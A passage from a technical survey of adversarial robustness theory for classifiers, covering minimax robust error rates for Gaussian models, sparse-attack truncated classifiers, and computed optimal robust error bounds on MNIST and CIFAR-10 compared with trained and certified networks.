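r = 2·‖μ − z‖,

where z is the permitted change nearest to μ and distances are in units of the noise. The optimal robust error is then Φ̄(r/2). Two problems with the same ordinary signal can have very different values of r. In their example, an ℓ∞ adversary has a budget of 6/√d. If all features have mean 6/√d, r is zero. If one feature has mean 6 and the others have mean zero, r is nearly 12.

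The excess error is the difference between the learner's robust error and the optimal one. The minimax excess error is the smallest value that any learning method can guarantee for all problems with the same r. Dan and colleagues show that it is of order

e^(−r²/8)·d/n,

up to a correction in the exponent that is small compared with r² when r is large.

The learning method estimates the mean and covariance from the data, finds the permitted change nearest to the estimated mean, and subtracts it from that mean before computing the weights. The estimates are off by about √(d/n). Because the true weights minimise the robust error, a small mistake in the weights increases that error only in proportion to the mistake's square, which gives the rate d/n.

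The subtraction matters when features differ in strength. In one of their simulations, one of 50 features has mean 1.1, the others have mean 0.1, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1. Even with unlimited data, a classifier that uses the sample mean as weights, as Schmidt and colleagues do, has a robust error of 0.199, compared with an optimum of 0.159.

Dan and colleagues prove the lower bound using the same fixed shift by z as when the means are known. The shift gives the learner an ordinary problem with mean μ − z. They show that every ordinary problem with signal-to-noise ratio r arises in this way from some adversarial problem, so robust learning is at least as hard as ordinary learning with the weaker signal.

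How much slower this makes robust learning depends on the length s of μ and on the budget. For an ℓ2 attack with noise of standard deviation 1, the ratio of the robust rate to the standard one is roughly the factor by which the attack raises the optimal error when the classes are far apart,

e^(sε − ε²/2).

The published exponent has the wrong sign, but the conclusions drawn from it are right. The ratio is bounded by a constant when ε is at most of order 1/s, grows as a power of d when sε is of order log d, and grows exponentially in d when sε is of order d. The last case requires s to be at least of order √d. The following examples use d = 10,000.

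| Signal length s | Budget ε | Ratio of robust to standard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| 9.2 | 1 | 6,000 |
| 100 | 50 | about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ |

The ratio in the last row compares two tiny excess errors, so it does not mean that a robust learner needs 10¹⁶⁰⁰ times as many examples to do well. The excess robust error is only of order d/n relative to the optimal robust error, up to powers of r.

These rates describe what happens as n grows while the problem stays fixed, so they don't apply to the very small samples of Schmidt and colleagues. For 100 million features and five examples, the formula would give an excess of almost zero, but the true robust error is close to 1/2.

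### When more data widens the gap

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, under ℓ∞ attacks, robust and standard classifiers can become less alike on unaltered inputs as both receive more data.

The classifiers are linear, with every weight between −1 and 1 in the simplest case. The loss on an input is the negative of the score times the label, so a confident correct answer has a lower loss than a hesitant one. For each feature, the standard learner multiplies each training value by its label, averages the results, and sets the weight to 1 or −1 to match the sign of the average. The robust learner does the same if the average exceeds ε in absolute value. Otherwise it sets the weight to zero, because the adversary could use that feature to raise the loss by more than the feature lowers it.

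Suppose a feature has mean μ > 0 and noise of standard deviation 2μ. The table gives the difference between the two expected losses on unaltered inputs, as a multiple of μ.

| Examples | Budget 0.5μ | Budget 1.5μ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

With very few examples, both learners do badly. More data soon help the standard learner, but the robust learner still often ignores the feature because the feature's sample average is below ε. If ε is below μ, the robust learner eventually starts using the feature, and the gap between the two learners closes. If ε is above μ, more data make the robust learner ignore the feature more consistently, so the gap keeps growing.

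With noise of standard deviation σ, Chen and colleagues prove that for ε < μ the gap grows at least until n reaches

max{ 1.5, 2·log(1/(1 − ε/μ)) }·(σ/μ)²,

and shrinks once n is larger than this by at most a constant multiple of (σ/μ)². The growing phase can therefore last arbitrarily long as ε approaches μ. (For ε > μ, they give the limit of the gap as 2μ. Their definitions give μ, because the best robust weight is 0 and not −1. The trends are the same.)

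Chen and colleagues' result is weaker than their conclusion that existing adversarial training must sacrifice accuracy on unaltered inputs. When all features are equally strong, μ is also the label-erasing budget, so the gap keeps growing only at budgets where no classifier can be robust. The gap is also in linear loss rather than error rate, and halving all of a classifier's weights changes its loss without changing any of its answers.

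### Learning a truncated classifier

*Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2024) studies sparse attacks, in which an adversary may overwrite k features of each example. The learner chooses the weights of a truncated linear classifier that give the fewest errors on the training examples under these attacks.

Such a learner might not succeed, however many examples it has. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that robust learning can need arbitrarily more examples than ordinary learning, or even be impossible. Chen and colleagues explain that the impossibility applies to learners that must choose a classifier from a fixed family, and that a learner can still succeed if it may go outside the family. Delgosha and colleagues therefore had to show that truncated classifiers are not one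 of the problematic families.

Standard methods for linear classifiers fail here because truncation is not linear. With k = 1 and equal weights, the inputs (10, 9, −100) and (−100, 1, 2) have truncated sums of 9 and 1, but their sum has a truncated sum of −90 rather than 10. Learning is also difficult because the learner has to consider the worst attack on every example, and the set of permitted attacks is unbounded and not convex.

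The proof replaces each truncated sum with many ordinary ones. Comparing every pair of weighted features gives their order, which determines the d − 2k features that survive truncation. The truncated sum then has the same sign as the ordinary sum over those features. There are C(d, 2) pairs and C(d, 2k) possible sets of surviving features, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so C(d, 2) + C(d, 2k) linear comparisons determine the classifier's answer.

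The worst attack makes the truncated sum lose the 2k largest or 2k smallest of its original terms, so checking two more sums of d − 2k features, rather than infinitely many attacks, is enough to determine whether an attack can succeed. With d adjustable weights, the number of possible patterns of right and wrong answers on n examples grows only as a polynomial in n. The learner therefore cannot fit arbitrary patterns, and its success on the training examples carries over to new inputs.

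With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's robust error exceeds that of the best truncated classifier by at most

c·√( d·log( e·n·[C(d, 2k) + C(d, 2)]/d ) / n ) + 5·√( 2·log(8/δ)/n ),

where c is a universal constant. This holds for every distribution of the data. Since log C(d, 2k) is of order k·log(d/k) for small k/d, the bound is useful only if n is large compared with d·k·log(d/k). Near the threshold, where k is about √d, that means more than d^1.5·log d examples. At d = 10,000 and k = 20, the first term falls to 0.1 only at about 270 million examples, even if c is 1.

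The theorem gives no lower bound on n, so a learner may need fewer examples than this. It compares the learner only with other truncated classifiers, which do poorly when k is a fixed multiple of √d. It also assumes that the learner finds the exact best weights on the training data, which may be infeasible.

For equally strong Gaussian features, far fewer examples are enough, as a calculation made here shows. Suppose that each feature has mean 1/√d or −1/√d in class +1, and the learner does not know which. It can estimate each sign from the training data and then take a majority vote of the features. With n = a·d examples, it gets a share Φ̄(−√a) of the signs right, and the robust error tends to

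Φ̄( 0.798·(1 − 2Φ̄(√a)) − 2k/√d ).

With d = 10,000 and 40,000 examples, the robust error against 20 overwritten features is 0.36, compared with 0.35 when the signs are known. A number of examples proportional to d is therefore enough to withstand a fixed multiple of √d changes, and far fewer would not be enough even without an adversary. This learner relies on the fact that the features are equally strong. The number of examples needed when the strengths are unknown and unequal appears to be an open question.

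### Budgets that depend on the sample size

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) gives a threshold for ℓ2 attacks that depends directly on n. It assumes that inputs fill a cube of fixed dimension d and that the probability of each label varies smoothly with the input. It does not assume normal distributions or a linear boundary. In the worst case, the learner's robust error exceeds the optimal standard error by the sum of a learning term that shrinks as n grows and an attack term that grows with the attack budget.

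Below a certain attack budget, the learning term dominates and the attack does not change the rate. This threshold is of order n^(−2/(d+2)) if the label probability changes at most in proportion to distance and inputs with nearly balanced labels are common enough. Leaving constants aside, a million examples give a threshold of 0.0001 for d = 1 and 0.1 for d = 10. The threshold is larger in ten dimensions because the learner's error is already so far above the optimum that a bigger attack adds little to it, not because the classifier is more robust.

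The attack term comes from small islands where the more likely label differs from that of the surroundings. An adversary can push inputs across the edge of any island the classifier keeps, but ignoring an island gives some unaltered inputs the wrong label. A robust learner should ignore islands below a certain size, which a standard learner would keep. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the budget is above the threshold and the label probability is rough enough, no learner achieves the best rate for both standard and robust error. In one example with d = 1 and a budget of n^(−1/2), the best robust excess is of order n^(−3/8), but a learner that also keeps the best standard rate reaches only n^(−1/3). At a million examples these are 0.006 and 0.010, again ignoring constants.

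Learning can be unstable when the budget is exactly at a threshold. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives an example with three equally common classes, in which the budget is just large enough for the adversary to move inputs from all three to one common point. The optimal robust error is then 2/3. If one class is slightly further away, the adversary can move only the other two to a common point, and the optimal robust error is 1/3. A tiny error in locating that class can therefore make a learner's estimate of the optimal error wrong by a factor of two. Even as the learner's estimates of the distribution improve, the corresponding robust classifiers need not converge to the robust classifier for the true distribution.

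## Images: computed bounds and trained networks

We have no formula for the distribution of photographs, so we cannot compute the optimal robust error on it directly. But if we treat every image in a finite labelled dataset as equally likely, the pairing argument becomes a problem that a computer can solve exactly.

### Matching images

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the optimal robust error for two classes at a time. They joined each pair of images from opposite classes that were at most 2ε apart, since the adversary can alter both into the same image. A standard algorithm then finds the largest set of joined pairs that uses no image twice. The best classifier fails on as many images as there are pairs in this set. With 2,000 images per class and 400 pairs, for example, the optimal robust error is 400/4,000, or 0.1.

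No image may appear twice, because counting every image with a close neighbour in the other class would overstate how many errors a classifier must make. If one badly drawn 7 is within reach of fifty different 3s, all fifty have such a neighbour, but a classifier can label them correctly by misclassifying only the 7. Dohmatob recommends the same kind of matching for computing his own lower bound.

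### Threes and sevens, cats and horses

Bhagoji and colleagues used two classes from each of three datasets, with 2,000 training images per class. The classes were 3s and 7s from MNIST's handwritten digits, dresses and sneakers from Fashion-MNIST's small greyscale pictures of clothing, and cats and horses from CIFAR-10's colour photographs. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Under ℓ∞ attacks, the optimal robust error for the digits and the clothing was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, where the adversary can turn every image into the same grey. The optimal error for cats and horses rose above zero only after 0.2. At the time, defences for CIFAR-10 had shown robustness only up to a budget of 0.1, so overlap between the sampled images could not explain the defences' errors.

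The bounds rise more gradually under ℓ2 attacks. Bhagoji and colleagues compared them with the error rates of adversarially trained networks on the same images. Without an attack, these networks correctly labelled 99.9% of the digits and clothing and 97% of the cats and horses. Under attack, they made more errors than the minimum set by the bounds, and the gap grew with the attack budget. Training no longer converged beyond a budget of 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. The true gaps may be larger, because a stronger attack might have found more errors.

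Reducing accuracy to chance took a much larger ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets. Bhagoji and colleagues infer that CIFAR-10's classes are better separated, but part of the difference comes from image size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and an MNIST image has 784, so changing every value by the same amount produces an ℓ2 distance about twice as large in CIFAR-10.

### More than two classes

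With three or more classes, considering pairs of images is not enough, so *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) replaces the matching with a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints. The classifier may answer at random, with probabilities that depend on the image it receives. For each image v in the dataset, let q_v be the probability that the classifier labels it correctly under the worst attack. If the adversary can turn several images of different classes into the same image, their q_v can sum to at most 1, because the classifier's probabilities for that shared image sum to 1. The optimal robust error is 1 minus the largest average q_v that these constraints allow.

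Any values of q_v that meet the constraints can be achieved by an actual classifier. Given an altered image x′, the classifier assigns each class a probability at least as large as the largest q_v among the dataset images of that class from which the adversary could have produced x′. The constraints guarantee that these minimum probabilities add up to at most 1.

Suppose three equally common classes each contain a single point, and the points form an equilateral triangle with each corner 3 from the centre. Any two corners are 5.2 apart, so an attack with a budget of 2.6 can move two of the points to the same place. Moving all three to the same place takes a budget of at least 3, which is just enough for each to reach the centre.

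| ℓ2 budget | Best randomised classifier | Best deterministic classifier |
|---|---|---|
| below 2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.6 up to just below 3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 or more | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In the middle range, the randomised classifier chooses with equal probability between the two classes that could have produced x′, so it is right half the time on every input, while a deterministic classifier can protect only one corner. Randomising never helps when there are only two classes. Dai and colleagues found the same behaviour with 1,000 normally distributed points around each corner. When the points were tightly clustered, the obvious division into three regions stopped being optimal at a budget of about 2.5.

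To check whether several images can be perturbed to the same point, the program computes the radius of the smallest ball that contains them and compares it with ε. The number of combinations grows so fast that the full calculation is infeasible for ten classes, but using only some of the constraints still gives a lower bound on the optimal error. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, the calculation took about three minutes with pairs and nearly three hours with triples. With groups of four, it had not finished after a day.

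Considering only pairs gives nearly the same bound as including larger groups. At a budget of 3, CIFAR-10 has about 3 million triples and 10 million groups of four that can meet, but including them did not change the bound. In problems with three classes, triples changed the bound only once the error exceeded 0.4. Dai and colleagues also computed an upper bound from a deterministic classifier. They put the images in random order and kept each image that came before every image it could be confused with. No two kept images can be confused, so some classifier labels all of them correctly. The upper and lower bounds nearly agree until the budget reaches about 3 for MNIST and 4.5 for CIFAR-10.

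Solving each pair of classes separately and combining the results takes less computation than the linear program, but it gave much lower values. The pairwise results did show which classes are hardest to separate. On MNIST at a budget of 3, the errors were concentrated in 4 against 9 and 7 against 9. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4, the hardest pair was birds and deer.

### Why a zero bound is weak evidence

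These bounds are exact for the images used to compute them but usually too low for the distribution those images come from. Let C be the best robust classifier for the whole distribution, with robust error L\*(ε). Averaged over random samples of images, C's robust error is also L\*(ε). The best classifier for each sample does at least as well on that sample as C, so the computed bound is at most L\*(ε) on average. The bound tends to rise as the sample grows, because larger samples tend to contain closer pairs of images.

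Dai and colleagues measured this effect on the digits 1, 4 and 7. The full training set has roughly 6,000 images of each.

| ℓ2 budget | Full training set | 1,000 training images per digit | About 1,000 test images per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0045 | 0.0020 | 0.0025 |
| 2.5 | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.088 | 0.077 |
| 3.5 | 0.259 | 0.228 | 0.218 |

The two smaller samples give similar bounds, while the full training set gives higher ones. Using six times as many images more than doubles the bound at a budget of 2 but raises it by only 13% at 3.5.

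A clearly positive bound is therefore strong evidence that every classifier has some robust error on the whole distribution. Replacing one image changes the computed optimum by at most one divided by the number of images. If the roughly 19,000 images behind the full-set column were independent draws, McDiarmid's inequality would give a probability below one in a million that the computed optimum exceeds its average by more than 0.02. At a budget of 3, every classifier for these three digits would then have a robust error of at least about 0.09 on the whole distribution.

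A bound of zero is much less informative, as the weak Gaussian features show. With 10,000 features and 2,000 samples per class, the closest two samples from opposite classes are about 136 apart, so the matching finds no pairs until the ℓ2 budget reaches about 68. The true label-erasing budget is 1. Even with no adversary, the matching would give an error of zero, while the best possible classifier errs on 15.9% of inputs. Every sample is unique, so an unrestricted classifier can memorise the samples and their labels.

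Images are a less extreme case because they vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. Otherwise, the MNIST bounds would also stay at zero. But nobody can tell from a single dataset how far its bound lies below the true value.

For the same reason, the calculation leaves out the error caused by ambiguous labels. If readers split evenly over whether a blurred digit is a 4 or a 9, any classifier will be wrong about half the time on digits like it, with or without an attack. If such digits made up 2% of the data, they would add one percentage point to the optimal standard error. But the blurred digit appears in the dataset only once, with one label, and the matching treats that label as certain. At budget zero, the calculation detects a conflict only when the same image appears more than once with different labels. Yang and colleagues found one such image in SVHN, a collection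 of 73,257 photographed house numbers.

The attack itself can also make images ambiguous. When the adversary moves a 4 and a 9 to a point halfway between them, a person might not know how to label the result either. The calculation keeps the original labels, so it counts one of the two as an error. Part of the rise in the MNIST bounds may therefore come from images that no longer look like any particular digit.

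### How far apart the classes are

The smallest distance between two images of different classes is simpler to measure than the matching. If the attack budget is less than half this distance, no two images of different classes can be perturbed into the same image, so the sampled images force no errors. Yang and colleagues measured these distances in the ℓ∞ norm for four training sets, including Restricted ImageNet, which contains larger photographs from selected ImageNet classes.

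| Images | Common test budget | Smallest distance between classes | Half of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

They first set aside a handful of images that were duplicates or mostly noise. The common budget is then well below half the distance in all four collections, though the margin for SVHN is only about 50%. Distances from test images to the nearest training image of another class were slightly larger.

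Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying classes may come closer together than their samples do, but argue that such close pairs must be rare because none appeared in the test sets. This argument works for exact look-alikes, but it doesn't rule out the situation in the Gaussian example, where the classes overlap heavily even though no two samples are close.

The ℓ∞ distance also makes separation easy to achieve. Two photographs are at least 0.2 apart if any one of their 3,072 colour values differs by 0.2, and even two photographs of cats usually differ by more than that. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that even when classes are separated, an image can lie closer to an image of another class than to any other image of its own. Nearest-neighbour classification can then fail even without an attack, as it does on the concentric spheres.

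### What the bounds leave unexplained

On the sampled images, trained networks are far from the optimum. Dai and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships, using TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalises changes in the network's answer under attack. At a budget where the optimal robust error is close to zero, the network's error on these images was about 0.6, compared with 0.67 for guessing among three classes. The gap between the network's error and the optimum was much larger than in the earlier experiments with two classes.

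Dai and colleagues tried larger networks, which helped only at the smallest budget tested, 1. They also tried training only on the images that an optimal classifier could reliably get right. At a budget of 3, this raised the error on the full set from 0.57 to 0.64.

They also compared the bounds with the best certified networks of 2023. An image counts toward a network's certified error unless a proof shows that no attack within the budget can succeed.

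| Images | ℓ2 budget | Certified error | Computed optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0.27 | 0 |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.44 | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |

Dai and colleagues also give exactly zero for MNIST at a budget of 2, but their own result for the digits 1, 4 and 7 implies at least 0.001. A certified error can overstate a network's weakness, since a network may withstand attacks even when no one can prove that it does. The differences in the table therefore reflect both errors that an attack could cause and the limits of the proof methods.

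Dai and colleagues found that some classifier labels all ten classes of CIFAR-10 training images correctly at a budget of 2, but training on cats and horses failed beyond a budget of 1.5. The failure on these images must therefore come from the network's design or the way it was trained, though we cannot tell which from the bound. This rules out the explanation Bhagoji and colleagues suggested, that training stops converging because many altered images end up close to the boundary between the classes.

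The problem looks different at small budgets, where the CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues failed under attack mainly on new images, so a robust classifier for the training images could be found. Yang and colleagues found large gaps between training and test accuracy in three robust training methods. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation, narrowed the gap, particularly for two of the three methods, so some of it was avoidable. The rest might come from having too few training images, or the optimal robust error for new photographs may be above zero. Both explanations are compatible with a computed optimum of zero on the training images.

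### Networks with a truncated first layer

For sparse attacks, the evidence on images comes from trained networks. Beliaev and colleagues used a network with five fully connected layers, where each first-layer unit normally computes a weighted sum of a digit's 784 pixels. They replaced this with a truncated sum, which discards the 10 largest and 10 smallest products of weight and pixel value. They truncated in the first layer so that altered pixels would have little effect on later layers. For CIFAR-10, they applied truncation before the first layer of VGG-19, a standard network for photographs, although their theory does not cover such networks.

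They then used adversarial training against Sparse-RS, an attack that searches at random for a few pixels, and values for them, that make the network misclassify the image. The attack needs only the network's outputs. During training, it could change 10 pixels and query the network 300 times per image. They added the altered images that fooled the network to the training data and used the attack to generate new ones every few rounds.

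The table gives the percentage of images that each network still labelled correctly after this training, for attacks with different numbers of queries.

| Images and network | Altered pixels | 300 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 3, 5 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST, truncated | 3 | 96 | 95 | 93 |
| MNIST, truncated | 5 | 94 | 90 | 82 |
| MNIST, truncated | 8 | 86 | 73 | 59 |
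| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 3 | 64 | 53 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8 | 53 | 40 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10, truncated | 3 | 78 | 72 | 68 |
| CIFAR-10, truncated | 8 | 71 | 61 | 53 |

Truncation barely changed accuracy on unaltered images, which was 98.7% with truncation and 98.0% without it on MNIST, and 87.3% and 87.7% on CIFAR-10. Truncation and adversarial training both contributed to the method. Without adversarial training, a network that truncated as many pixels as the adversary could alter lost all its accuracy once that number reached 13. Adversarial training without truncation did not help the MNIST network.

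These accuracies are upper limits on the networks' accuracy under the strongest possible attack. There are about 3 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 8 of 784 pixels, and the attack used here tried at most 5,000 alterations. With 8 pixels altered, accuracy on MNIST fell by 14 points between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, so a longer search would probably have lowered it further.

The ordinary network's collapse on MNIST also has a simple cause. Beliaev and colleagues usually let altered pixels take values far outside the range of a real image, so one enormous value could dominate every sum in the first layer. To measure how much this mattered, they used a second attack, the Pointwise attack. It adds random black and white pixels until the network fails, then restores as many of them as it can while the network still gives a wrong answer. The result is the median number of altered pixels needed per image.

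| Images and network | Values up to 100 times the normal range | Normal range only |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1 | 13 |
| MNIST, truncated | 17 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 2 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, truncated | 11 | 17 |

A system that receives images can first clip every pixel to the normal range, which turns any attack in the middle column into one in the last. The last column is therefore the fairer comparison for images. On MNIST, truncation raises the number of pixels in that column from 13 to 21, a much smaller gain than the increase from 1 to 17 in the middle column. On CIFAR-10, the gain in the last column remains large.

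Two older defences look better by this standard than in the comparison Beliaev and colleagues emphasise. Analysis by Synthesis relies on models that generate images. On MNIST, attacks had to alter 21 or 22 pixels to fool it when values stayed in the normal range, about the same as for truncation, but it failed completely when values left that range. The Sparse-RS attack also cut its accuracy against 12 altered pixels to 45%, from the 78% reported earlier. Randomised ablation classifies thousands of copies of an image with many pixels removed and takes a majority vote. Its reported median was 31 pixels, more than truncation achieved. Beliaev and colleagues describe it in one place as ineffective against values outside the normal range, but elsewhere they say they could not run this test. Truncation's advantage over both is speed, because it adds little computation to an ordinary network.

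### Why √d is not a limit for images

An MNIST image has d = 784 pixels, so √d is 28. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so √d is about 55. If the adversary always overwrites all three colours of a pixel, there are only 1,024 units to attack, and √d is 32. These numbers are not necessarily the most pixels that any classifier could tolerate losing.

However, the theory gives only a rate of growth, and the budget itself depends on the problem. For equally weak Gaussian features with an error of 0.159 on unaltered inputs, the label-erasing budget is 0.4√d, or about 11 features out of 784. Its closeness to the 13 pixels at which truncation alone failed on MNIST is a coincidence. An ordinary network misclassifies only 0.7% of unaltered digits, and two Gaussian classes with that error and 784 equal features would have a label-erasing budget of about 27.

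Correlation between neighbouring pixels can raise the threshold much further. Suppose we enlarge an image by replacing each pixel with a 4 × 4 block of copies. Two images that differed in n pixels now differ in 16n, so the adversary needs 16 times the budget to make them identical, but √d has grown only by a factor of 4. A classifier can often guess an overwritten pixel in a real photograph from its neighbours too, even though they aren't exact copies.

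The threshold is usually lower when some pixels carry more information than others. Many pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are black in almost every digit and carry no information. If only 400 of the 784 pixels were useful, the relevant square root would be 20, and the adversary would need even fewer changes if a few strokes held most of the evidence. The limited range of pixel values prevents one pixel from dominating a sum, but it does not by itself raise the threshold, because the adversary can still erase the evidence in a pixel by overwriting it with an ordinary value.

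In principle, the matching could replace √d with a number computed for the images themselves, by joining two images that differ in at most 2k pixels. This would be nearly useless for photographs, because two photographs differ at least slightly in almost every pixel, so the computed error would stay at zero until k was close to half the number of pixels. The same thing happens with 10,000 Gaussian features, where the matching finds no pairs until k reaches 5,000, although about 40 changes are enough to erase the label. A useful calculation for photographs would first need a threshold below which a difference between two pixels counts as zero.
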